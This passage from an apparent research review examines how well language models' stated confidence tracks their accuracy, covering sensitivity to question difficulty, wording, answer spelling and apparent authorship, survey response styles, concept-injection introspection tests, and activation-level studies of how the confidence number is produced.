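Some models also barely lower their confidence when questions get harder. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested three models from 2024 on multiple-choice science questions at high-school, college and expert level. GPT-4o got 72% of the high-school physics questions and 35% of the expert chemistry questions right. Its accuracy and calibration errors imply average confidence of roughly 93% and 84%, so confidence fell by about 9 points while accuracy fell by 37. For Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, the same calculation gives falls in confidence of about 7 and 6 points, while accuracy fell by 29 and 16.

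Xu and colleagues then asked models to read ten questions and estimate how many they could answer correctly, and collected the answers in a separate prompt. The fairest comparison is with a prompt that asks for the same estimate after the model has answered all ten. Separating the estimate from the answers lowered the ECE, averaged over nine combinations of subject and level, from 0.247 to 0.145 for Llama, from 0.387 to 0.138 for Claude and from 0.179 to 0.132 for GPT-4o. These averages are calculated from the paper's individual results because its column of averages swaps Claude and GPT-4o. The paper also reports a 58% improvement over ordinary prompting for GPT-4o, but that figure belongs to Claude, and GPT-4o improved by 43%.

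GPT-4o's answer-free estimates also followed difficulty more closely than its ordinary stated confidence did. On two samples of 100 open-ended questions, its accuracy was 74% on the easier set and between 31% and 36% on the harder one, depending on the prompt. Its ordinary stated confidence rose from 77% on the easier set to 87% on the harder set, while its answer-free estimate fell from 75% to 25%.

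Llama's and Claude's answer-free estimates stayed fairly flat and were mostly lower, which improves calibration on hard questions but worsens it on easy ones. On college biology, where Llama got 90% right, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.050 to 0.171.

This is compatible with ADVICE, which improved calibration by making confidence depend more on the answer. The two methods improve different things. ADVICE improved discrimination between individual answers, which an estimate for a whole group can't provide.

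All three of these models are old, and not all models are insensitive to difficulty. On LifeEval, where the researchers could calculate the true probabilities, reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than chat models did.

### Confidence that follows a persona

Xu and colleagues also told the models to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. All three models reported more confidence as experts and less as laymen, although their accuracy stayed about the same.

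This is partly a failure of role-play. If a model plays a layman, a low estimate makes sense because a real layman would do badly on expert chemistry. But the model then answers the questions with its full ability, so the estimate is too low.

Personas that specified gender, race or age lowered confidence in Llama and Claude without much effect on accuracy, while GPT-4o changed little. Llama and Claude reported lower confidence with female personas than with male ones. The results for race are unreliable because the paper's introduction describes the Asian persona as more confident than others, while its conclusion lists it among the underconfident ones.

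### Insensitivity to a requested level

Researchers can also fix the confidence level and ask for an answer to match. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini for lower and upper bounds on the answers to numerical questions. The prompt specified how sure the model should be, from 60% to 95%, that the true answer lay between the bounds. A forecaster whose errors follow a normal distribution would need a 95% interval about 2.3 times as wide as its 60% interval.

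The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the correct answer.

| Questions | 60% requested | 80% requested | 95% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Medicine | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69% | 68% | 67% |

GPT-4o-mini's success rate hardly depended on the requested confidence level. GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern, and step-by-step reasoning didn't change it. GPT-4o-mini's medical intervals look perfectly calibrated at 60% only because its nearly fixed success rate happens to match that level.

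Bahaj and colleagues also found almost no correlation between interval width and the requested confidence level. This is weaker evidence than the success rates, because the correct answers range from small numbers to trillions. Such differences in size would keep the correlation near zero even if the model doubled the width of every interval when asked for a higher level.

A possible error in the prompt complicates the result. For a 95% interval, the chance that the true value is below the lower bound should be 2.5%, but the formula in the published template gives 52.5%. If the models received that number, their instructions were contradictory, though the template also states the requested level plainly.

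The width of the intervals, relative to the size of their endpoints, did vary with the type of question. It was greatest for financial reports, where the models did worst, and smallest for general knowledge, where they did best. Bahaj and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have some awareness of difficulty but can't adjust their confidence on request. Part of the difference may come from how they measured width. An interval that includes zero gets a high relative width even when both endpoints are small, and some of the financial answers are negative or close to zero.

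## Reports that change with the wording, the format or the author of the answer

Confidence reports can also fail in the opposite way, by changing even though the answer stays the same. To test for this, researchers keep the question and the answer fixed and vary how the prompt asks for confidence, how it spells the answer, or who appears to have given it. None of these changes affects whether the answer is correct, so confidence should stay roughly the same.

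### One question in three formats

Ghosh and colleagues asked their five small Qwen2.5 models for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a decision to answer or pass when wrong answers lose points. They decided before the experiment that if the formats measured one stable property of the model, every pair of formats should have a rank correlation of at least 0.60.

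| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

All three pairs fell far short, partly because of a ceiling effect. Of the 15,000 reported numbers, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with anything.

Suppose the models had passed on all 1,879 questions with a lower number, as well as on the 26.8% of the other questions that they did pass on. Even in this best case, the correlation would be only about 0.50 if we treat the numbers simply as high or low. The models would give low numbers on 13% of the questions but pass on 36%, and this difference in thresholds lowers the correlation even if both formats draw on the same evidence. Differences between 90 and 100 could raise the correlation only if they were informative.

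The ceiling can't explain the whole result. It pulls a correlation towards zero, but the correlation between numbers and passes was slightly negative, with a 95% interval from −0.111 to −0.030. Differences between models might explain this, for example if one model always reported 100 but often passed. Ghosh and colleagues give only one correlation for each pair of formats, so readers can't check. The correlation between labels and passes, which doesn't involve the numbers, was still only 0.247. Some of the labels bunched too, as the 7-billion-parameter base model used almost nothing but CERTAIN and NO_IDEA.

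Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also link bunching to weak correlations in a broader study, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, which compared stated confidence from 0 to 10 with token probabilities in 30 open models. On classification tasks, the average correlation between the two across individual questions was only 0.135. The correlation tended to be higher where stated confidence was more spread out. In the larger instruction-tuned models, the token probabilities also bunched, mostly near 1. This evidence is correlational, and more spread also went with larger gaps between the two measures, so making reports more varied would not necessarily make them more accurate.

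The three-format result is therefore good evidence that these models' reports aren't interchangeable, but it exaggerates how much their underlying judgements conflict. It also comes from models in one family, none with more than 7 billion parameters, and larger models may be more consistent.

### Rewording the question

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested rewordings on 11 models, most of them with between 7 and 123 billion parameters. They measured robustness as:

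robustness = 1 − (1/N) Σ sᵢ

N is the number of questions, and sᵢ is the standard deviation across prompts of the confidence reported for question i, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison includes only prompts that led to equivalent answers, to keep the answer fixed.

Ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "Answer the question as short as possible", gave a robustness of 0.986, meaning that reported confidence for a typical question varied by about 1.4 points out of 100. This is an easy test because the later request for confidence was always the same. Seven versions of that request gave a robustness of 0.913, meaning that reported confidence varied by about 8.7 points. Three of these versions used different numeric scales, two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two offered 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain".

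Some of this variation may come from the conversion to numbers. Xia and colleagues counted "Almost certain" as 0.95, so a model that chose the top of every scale would still vary by about 2 points. They also describe the "certainty" prompt as using a scale from 0 to 1, but the scale in its published text is 0 to 10.

Larger models' reports correlated better across the seven requests. Reports from models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent, especially when the phrases were options in a multiple-choice list. Changing the scale or a single word affected the reports less than switching from numbers to phrases, so some of the instability in the small Qwen models may come from their size and from the large differences between their three formats.

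Some individual cases are much more extreme than these averages. The largest model in the study, Mistral with 123 billion parameters, correctly answered titanium to all ten versions of one question, but stated 100% confidence five times and 0% five times. The question wrongly gives titanium's atomic weight as 22, which is its atomic number, and this error may have made the model's confidence reports less stable.

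*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified the internal components that contributed most to inflated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B, then repeated the search with three other wordings of the request. Each time, between six and eight of the original top ten components remained in the top ten. At least in this one small model, different wordings therefore involve many of the same components, even where the wording changes the reported confidence.

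### Praise, criticism and irrelevant text

Zhang and colleagues also added criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the start of the prompt. All three raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probabilities.

The paper concludes that a prompt's tone changes how confident a model sounds. But irrelevant text had the same kind of effect as praise and criticism, so tone may matter less than the extra text itself. The weaker correlation might also be a ceiling effect, because raising reports that are already high leaves less room for them to differ. Telling the models to reflect their internal probabilities didn't significantly improve the correlation.

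Worked examples that show a model how to format its confidence can also influence the number it reports. When the examples all had the same confidence score, the models' reports tended to cluster around a few values, and very high example scores raised the reports. Examples with slightly different scores worked better.

### How the answer is written

The spelling of an answer can affect a model's reported confidence more than whether the answer is correct. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They inserted an answer into the model's reply and let the model write only the probability.

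On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, models reported 11.4 points more confidence out of 100 in the main reference form than in the first listed alternative, although both were correct. The difference disappeared when the two forms were identical. It ranged from 3.0 points for Llama-3-8B to 22.5 for Qwen3.5-9B. The model's own correct answer matched the main form in 77% of cases and the first alternative in only 18%, so familiarity with a form may raise confidence.

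Across the four question sets, the correct reference answer got only 5.6 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. It got less confidence in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. On trivia, replacing the main form of the correct answer with the first alternative reversed the order, and the wrong answers then got 1.9 points more on average.

The reported confidence depended partly on the answer. When Kim and Kang inserted an answer that was correct for a different, unrelated question, average confidence was only 18%. These models could reject an answer that made no sense, but were poor at telling a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

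Token probabilities are no steadier as a basis for comparison. For each model's own answers, Kim and Kang measured the average token probability in different prompts. It was 0.149 when the prompt contained only the question, and 0.732 in the prompt that had produced the answer and also asked for confidence. The ranking changed too:

| Measure of confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
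| Token probability in the original prompt | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |

Stated confidence performs better than token probability in one context and worse in the other, although the answers and their correctness are the same. Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess. Adding the request for a probability barely affected the ranking. This could explain some of the conflicting results in studies that compare the two measures, because they use token probabilities from different contexts.

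### Who supplied the answer

Kim and Kang found that when a model was wrong, it gave its own answer 4.4 points more confidence than it gave another model's wrong answer. The prompt didn't say who had written either answer, and both appeared in the same place, so the difference can't come from a label such as "your answer" or from the answer's placement.

Higher confidence in a model's own answer than in an alternative may not be favouritism, because the model usually chooses the answer it considers most likely. By that reasoning, a model's wrong answer should also get more confidence than the correct one it didn't choose, but the two differed by only 0.8 points. When the model was right, its answer and a differently worded version of the reference answer also got nearly the same confidence.

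*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* instead varied who appeared to have written the answer. The experiment gave six open models four-option questions and placed each option in turn either in the assistant's message, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's. The table shows how much higher confidence was, in points out of 100, when the answer was in the assistant's message than when it was in the user's.

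| Report | Average of six models | Range | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false probability | 15.8 | 7.0 to 31.2 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 1.5 to 35.4 | 11.2 |
| Label | 26.8 | 2.5 to 46.1 | 22.2 |

The paper calls this an ownership bias. It argues that a general tendency to agree with users would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers. The same pattern appeared on open-ended questions, where percentages rose by 8 to 17 points on average.

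Larger models did not reliably show a smaller effect. In percentage reports, the effect was smaller in the larger of the two Llama models but greater in the larger Qwen and Gemma models. Reports that are steadier under rewording are therefore not necessarily steadier when the author of the answer changes.

The prompt asked about "your answer" when the answer was in the assistant's message and "the answer" when it was in the user's, so the wording changed along with the position and may explain part of the result. The experiment also used all four options, so the models hadn't chosen most of the answers attributed to them. The result is therefore about apparent authorship, whereas Kim and Kang's 4.4 points concern answers the model really produced. The much larger gap here suggests that attribution matters more, though the models and prompts differed.

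Calibration also improved when the answer moved to the user's message. For percentages, average ECE fell from 0.608 to 0.429. But almost anything that lowers inflated reports will improve ECE on this test, because exactly one option in four is correct and the average confidence should therefore be 25%. The reports were still too high. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 135% and 243% with user messages and between 198% and 315% with assistant messages, depending on the format.

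Moving the answers from the assistant's message to the user's may have done more than lower every confidence score. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was near 0 in the user's message and as high as 60% in the assistant's. At least for those answers, whether the reported confidence was a useful warning or misleading depended on the apparent author.

### What stability can show

Staying the same under all these changes isn't enough to make a confidence report good. A model that reports 95 after every answer, whatever the prompt, would have a perfect robustness score of 1. The rank correlation used in the three-format test would be undefined for this model because its reports don't vary.

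The two measures can also differ when reports are informative. The imaginary model C reports 90 or 50, and D sorts the answers identically but reports 99 or 95. If a change of wording turned C's reports into D's, the rank correlation would be 1, since the order is unchanged, but the robustness score would be 0.865. The reports would need a different correction for each prompt, but would be equally informative about the model's errors under both.

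The higher correlations in larger models are more encouraging than a high robustness score, because a model that always reports the same confidence can't produce them. But reports based only on how hard each question looks would also correlate across wordings.

Xia and colleagues simulated this case with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. The reports had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, and they stayed the same when the wording of an answer changed but its meaning didn't. In tests on real models, the method with the best overall rank across six measures was a probe that predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly, so its confidence never changed with the answer.

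Sensitivity is the extent to which confidence differs more between answers with different meanings than between paraphrases. Stated confidence scored at least 0.98 for stability on all four question sets, but only 0.03 to 0.08 for sensitivity. Sensitivity can also mislead, because it ignores the direction of a change. In a simulation, random reports of 0 or 1 scored 0.18 for sensitivity.

Stated confidence was very stable in these tests, but its small changes had almost nothing to do with which answer was correct. Its sensitivity was 0.084 when two answers were both right or both wrong, and 0.089 when only one was right. Between the same two cases, the sensitivity of P(True) rose from 0.231 to 0.347.

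## Response styles in questionnaires and introspective reports

Survey researchers detect acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, by reversing the meaning of a question and checking whether the answer reverses too. Rewording a question without changing its meaning is not enough, because a respondent who gives the same answer to everything will look consistent. Two other response styles are extreme responding, a tendency to choose the ends of the scale, and midpoint responding, a tendency to choose the middle.

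### One statement and its reverse

A questionnaire on attitudes to change at work includes the statement "I don't like changes", which people rate from 1 to 5, with higher numbers for stronger agreement. Suppose it also included "I like changes". Four people might answer like this:

| Respondent | "I don't like changes" | "I like changes" | Agreement index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes changes | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
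| Likes changes | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Always picks the middle | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |

The index is the average of the two ratings, each converted to a number from 0 to 1. Someone who agrees with one statement should disagree with the other, so attitudes cancel out. The third respondent agrees with both, which pushes the index above 0.5. Anyone who saw only the first answer would think this person disliked changes.

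One pair of statements can't establish a response style, since people may like some changes and dislike others, so researchers average over many items. The index misses the fourth respondent, whose answers look like those of someone with no strong opinion. To detect extreme and midpoint responding, researchers count how often a respondent uses the endpoints and the middle of the scale, and compare the counts with other people's.

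### Models as survey respondents

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questionnaire items about their work in 2020. They gave each model the profiles of 100 of the employees, with details such as age, role and length of service, and asked it to answer as each person. Two parts of the questionnaire contain reversed items, which let them calculate an agreement index.

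On average, the models agreed only slightly more than the employees, by 0.24 standard deviations of the employees' scores. Individual models ranged from −0.54 (Claude Sonnet 5) to +1.26 (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite). All six Claude models agreed less than the employees, and all four GPT-5 models agreed more. These scores are relative to people, who may acquiesce themselves, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that a model has no such tendency.

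Most models also handled reversed items sensibly. In repeat runs with 31 of these models, ratings of ordinary and reversed items were negatively correlated in every model, with an average correlation of −0.52.

The models differed from the employees much more in how they used the scale. The employees chose an endpoint for 27% of items and the midpoint for 21%, while the models averaged about 5% and 38%. All 37 models used the endpoints less and the midpoint more than the employees did.

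Many models do nearly the opposite when they report confidence in their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly reported 100 in Dai and Wang's experiments but chose an endpoint here for only about 4% of items, so a model can favour the top of one scale and avoid the ends of another.

However, these central answers may come from sensible prediction rather than a response style. If a model is given only a person's age, job and a few similar details, its best guess at their answer will often be close to the average. People who share that profile would still give a wide range of answers, so a model that guesses this way would choose the endpoints less often than they do.

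Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also asked six models to answer like a real, varied respondent. The models' use of endpoints rose from 4% to 10%, and their use of the midpoint fell from 37% to 32%. Showing the models three real employees' answers instead made almost no difference. The standard prompt already told the models to use the full scale, because several models had defaulted to the middle in pilot runs. The pattern is therefore hard to remove by instruction, whether it comes from habit or from predicting the average.

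### A preference for "yes" or "no"

In yes/no questions, acquiescence appears as too many "yes" answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested for it by asking five models about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question might ask whether a contract clause was valid or void. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed that it was valid.

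On the 3,394 English questions, all five models rejected the first option more often when it was posed as a yes/no question. GPT-4o, for example, chose the second option 37% of the time in the neutral version and answered "no" 63% of the time in the yes/no version. Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no" in English, whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. The models showed no clear pattern in German or Polish.

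The claim that the models lean toward "no" regardless of what it means is doubtful. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" amounts to choosing the first option, but Braun compares the number of these answers with how often the models chose the second option in the neutral version.

Comparing the two opposite questions is fairer. A consistent model would say "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so its two rates of "yes" should average 50%. The table shows the rates calculated from Braun's English counts.

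| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this measure, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o has almost no bias. In Polish, all five average above 50%, ranging from 53% to 81%.

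The extra "no" answers to plain yes/no questions may come partly from the neutral version used for comparison, which always put the option matching "yes" first. If models tend to pick the first option, they would choose it too often in the neutral version, and the drop in the yes/no version would look like a preference for "no". The table isn't a perfect test either, because "Do you disagree?" is an unusual question.

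When the correct answers are known, researchers can measure the bias without a neutral version. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short inferences with words such as "probably" and "must". For example, if someone must be at a party, is it true that they are probably there? The correct answer is "yes", but it becomes "no" when the question asks whether this is false. The bias score is:

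bias = accuracy when "yes" is correct − accuracy when "no" is correct

Scores can range from −1 for a model that always says "no" to +1 for one that always says "yes". The models tested ranged from −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B to +0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B, so the direction of the bias depends on the model. It varies even within the Qwen3 family, which scored −0.57 at 4 billion parameters, +0.28 at 8 billion and −0.39 at 14 billion. Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards "no" at −0.25, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly towards "yes" at +0.10.

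Qwen3-0.6B got 54.8% of the questions right even though it answered "yes" to nearly all of them. Hasan and colleagues therefore also measured each model's accuracy on the type of question it did worse on, either those where "yes" was correct or those where "no" was. Only nine of the 29 models exceeded 50% on this measure. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so some of the models may do better when they reason first.

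The way a question is reversed also matters. Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5% of questions worded with "incorrect" or "invalid", but to 84.5% of the same questions worded with "not correct" or "not valid", and its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. People often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, so a "yes" may mean that the statement is correct. A reversed question is a good control only if the meaning of "yes" is clear.

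### "Yes, I notice something"

Reports about internal states are harder to check, because researchers usually don't know what state the model is in. Concept injection avoids this problem by putting a known pattern into the model's activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, at Anthropic, obtained such patterns by comparing a model's activations on two texts, such as one in capital letters and one in ordinary type. He explained in the prompt that he might inject a "thought", then added the difference to the model's activations and asked whether it detected one.

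Here a hit is a report of a thought after an injection, and a false alarm is the same kind of report without an injection. A hit rate of 20% is good evidence of detection if the false-alarm rate is close to 0, but no evidence if the false-alarm rate is also 20%.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the most favourable layer and strength. Anthropic's production models had almost no false alarms, but base models, which have had no post-training, had many, so a base model's "yes" is much weaker evidence that it detected a concept.

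A model is also less likely to answer correctly by accident when asked whether it notices a thought than when asked what it is thinking. An injected pattern for "love" can make a model write "love" just by making that word more likely, but there is no obvious reason it would make "yes" more likely.

A low hit rate with almost no false alarms may also mean that a model is biased toward answering "no", even when it has some evidence of an injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites earlier work by Vogel, who found that smaller models gave "yes" a higher probability after an injection even though they didn't report one. Lindsey found that some older Claude models did better in versions trained to avoid refusals. A "no" is therefore weak evidence that the model can't detect the injection.

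### More controls for a "yes"

An injection might make a model say "yes" to any question, even if the model gives no false alarms on ordinary control trials. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests this in models that process images as well as text by asking unrelated factual questions during the injection. In one set of 100 questions, the injections never changed a correct "no" to "yes". The false-alarm rate was 0.3% in 972 trials without an injection.

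A model might also react to any disturbance of its activations, so the same study injected random patterns. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of the concept injections and 9% of the random ones, and made no reports when there was no injection, so its reports depended on the kind of pattern injected. But it named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% when it received the injection without a question about its thoughts. There is therefore little evidence that it could identify the injected concept, although it could often report an injection.

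*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* describes a similar gap in a Qwen and a Llama model. The Qwen model had no false alarms in 30 control trials and the Llama model had none in 50, but with so few trials, the true rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. Both models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. The paper's heading for this result is "Models love apples", which suggests they had a favourite guess.

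A favourite guess is also a response bias. A model that always says "apple" will be right whenever researchers inject the concept of an apple. To correct for this, researchers need to know how often the model names a concept after they inject a different one.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) separates detection from naming in another way. The researchers begin the model's reply with a statement that it has detected a thought, then measure how well it names the concept, regardless of how willing it is to say "yes". The study counts a model as showing introspective awareness only if its hit rate exceeds its false-alarm rate. This is a sensible minimum, but the unrelated questions and random patterns are still needed to rule out other explanations.

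These experiments show that some models' reports depend on the injected pattern, at least under unusual laboratory conditions. Details of those reports may still be inaccurate. When Opus 4.1 described an injected thought as "overly intense", for example, Lindsey treated the description as a possible embellishment. The hit and false-alarm rates also don't show whether a model has subjective experience, a question that Lindsey leaves open.

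### When the hit rate can't vary

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six open models could tell their own words from a user's. The models either received a pair of words or completed a pair themselves, then labelled the second word "external" or "internal". In the first experiment, all six correctly labelled every word they had generated, which was easy because the word was still in the conversation.

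If "internal" counts as the positive answer, every model had a hit rate of 100%. Sensitivity and criterion, the signal-detection measures of discrimination and bias, then both depend only on the false-alarm rate, so they can't be separated. When the steps of the task came in separate messages, Gemma 3 12B labeled 52% of the user's words as its own, and Llama 3.3 70B labeled none that way. Gemma may have been unable to tell the sources apart, or it may have had a fairly good signal but answered "internal" whenever it was unsure, and either is compatible with a perfect hit rate.

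Ranjan and colleagues recognise that their sensitivity measure doesn't work here, but they still take the negative criterion values as confirming a bias towards "internal". But when the hit rate is at its ceiling, even a few false alarms make the criterion negative.

Some errors also arose before the models judged the source. When Gemma 3 12B did the whole task in one message, it failed to copy 63% of the user's words correctly. It identified the source in all 53 cases where it copied the word correctly.

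The second experiment delayed the source questions until the models had seen or completed 10 or 20 pairs. Hit rates then fell below 100%, and the bias became visible. Without feedback, the models correctly labelled 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, calling the other 62% "external". Most models had a sensitivity near 0, so their apparent success with the user's words came largely from a preference for "external". Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, with a sensitivity of about 2.0 after 10 pairs.

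Even Llama's result doesn't demonstrate access to internal states, because the earlier conversation was still in its context and it could have used the text alone. In a related experiment, Lindsey kept the text the same and changed only the activations. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it didn't belong, and the model later said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. A general habit of disowning odd words can't explain this change. But the injection may have just made "bread" seem to fit the context better, which wouldn't require the model to consult any record of what it intended to write.

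## How the reported number is produced inside the model

There are two main accounts of how a model produces a confidence report. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, argue that a model evaluates its answer before the prompt asks about confidence, stores the result just after the answer, and retrieves it when asked. *Wired for Overconfidence* describes a small group of components, mostly in the later layers, that raise the reported number largely regardless of whether the answer is correct. The first account implies that reports contain some self-assessment, while the second describes something more like a response bias.

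### How researchers intervene on activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP blocks transform the information at each token separately. A token's activations can depend on the text before it but not after it.

A probe can show that activations contain information about confidence, but not that the model uses it. To find that out, researchers change the activations and check whether the report changes:

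- Steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations, such as the average difference between answers with high and low reported confidence. Lindsey's concept injection used the same technique.
- Patching starts by damaging the input so that the report changes. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token and one layer, and measures how much of the original report returns.
- Swapping copies activations from one question into another. If they carry confidence, a copy from a low-confidence answer should lower the report on a high-confidence one.
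- Ablation removes what is specific to a question, often by replacing the activations with an average over many questions.

### The token after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Their prompt showed a trivia question and an answer, described as one the model had given before. The prompt then had a line break, instructions to choose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. The line break is the post-answer token, and the last colon is the reporting position, where the model produces its label.

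The post-answer token comes before the request for confidence, so its activations can't depend on that request. If the model computed its confidence only after the request, steering at this token should have little effect.

The steering pattern was the difference in activations between 25 answers with the highest confidence label and 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Steering at the post-answer token had a large effect. Adding the pattern raised reported confidence and subtracting it lowered confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the reporting position, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the line break or at the last token before the answer.

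In the patching test, the researchers replaced the answer tokens with averages, and Gemma's reports fell to the lowest label. Restoring the post-answer token at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. If a report had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, a recovery of that size would bring it back to about 0.27. Restoring the token after that one recovered nothing.

Replacing the activations at the post-answer token with those from another question also moved the reported confidence towards that question's. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so the shift was not just disruption from inserting another question's activations. However, none of these tests compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question. They show that this token carries information that drives the report, but that information could partly reflect how familiar the topic is to the model.

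### Tracing the route to the report

Kumaran and colleagues traced how the information travels by stopping some tokens from attending to others and counting how often the reported confidence changed. They used a very short prompt with a scale from 0 to 9. When the reporting position couldn't attend to the post-answer token, up to 21% of reports changed, with the greatest effect around layers 30 to 36. When it couldn't attend to the question and answer, only about 10% changed, no more than in a control test. Stopping the post-answer token from attending to the answer changed about 20% of reports, peaking at layers 22 to 28. The order of these layers fits a signal that goes from the answer to the post-answer token and then to the report.

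The route was less clear in the main prompt with ten labels:

| Blocked attention | Reports that changed |
|---|---|
| From the reporting position to the question and answer | about 10%, as in the control |
| From all later tokens to the post-answer token | 20% |
| From all later tokens to the answer | 70% |
| The same, but the post-answer token can still attend to the answer | 40% |

Here, blocking only the direct link between the reporting position and the post-answer token had no effect. The researchers suggest that the information passes through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions between them.

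The blocking experiments do not rule out a computation made on request, though the researchers conclude that they do. The instruction tokens can also attend to the answer, and in the last row, 40% of reports changed even though the post-answer token had full access to it. Some of the evaluation may therefore happen while the model processes the request. The researchers themselves describe stored confidence as the dominant route and allow for others.

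It is also uncertain whether the model evaluates its answer while writing it. The experiments directly show only that the evaluation precedes the request, because the answer was already in the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues point out that a model computes the same activations whether it writes a text or reads it, but this holds only if the preceding text is the same. Gemma had originally written its answers under a different prompt, which began with the confidence instructions.

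The main pattern also appeared with a scale from 0 to 100, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen2.5-7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering, patching and swapping at the post-answer token worked but ablation did not. Information about confidence was spread across the reasoning, so the model probably did not need that one token.

If a model's reported confidence reflects an evaluation of its answer and not just of the question, the reports should improve after the model has answered. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence stated after answering was better calibrated and predicted correctness better than confidence stated beforehand. The gains were generally modest and were largest in mathematics.

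### More than token probabilities

A stored confidence signal could simply summarise the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by predicting Gemma's stated confidence from six summaries of those probabilities, such as the average and the minimum. They then added the activations at the post-answer token and measured the improvement:

unique share = R²(activations and probabilities) − R²(probabilities)

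The six summaries explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence (R²), and the activations explained a further 38%. The 38% figure comes from layer 40, well after the layers where steering at this token worked best, so it doesn't measure exactly the signal that the steering experiments changed.

The steering results also support the conclusion that Gemma's stated confidence is not just a translation of its token probabilities into words. The last token before the answer produces the probabilities for the answer's first token, yet steering, patching and ablation at that position had no detectable effect on the reported confidence.

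Kumaran and colleagues call this a richer evaluation of the answer, but "different" would be safer. The extra 38% is variation in the confidence Gemma reports, not in whether its answers are correct, and a habit of reporting more confidence on some topics than others would also contribute to it. The average token log-probability predicted correctness slightly better than the reported labels did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71, although the labels were tested on a larger sample. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports that later work by Kumaran found that a state just after the answer in Gemma models also encodes whether the model will give the answer or withhold it.

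### Components that raise the number

*Wired for Overconfidence* looks at much smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They answered factual questions and then reported their confidence from 0 to 99. To trace the report back through the model, the researchers needed a single quantity that changes smoothly. They used logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities:

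high-minus-low = average logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − average logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

A large positive value means that the model leans towards a high report. Taking the difference matters because an intervention that merely damages the model could lower all the logits together. The measure uses only the first token of each number. If Qwen2.5 uses a separate token for each digit, as related Qwen3 models do, the measure compares first digits of 7 to 9 with first digits of 0 to 3, which is coarse but adequate for telling high reports from low ones. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things that are often obscure, changes in the measure correlated with changes in the reported number at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

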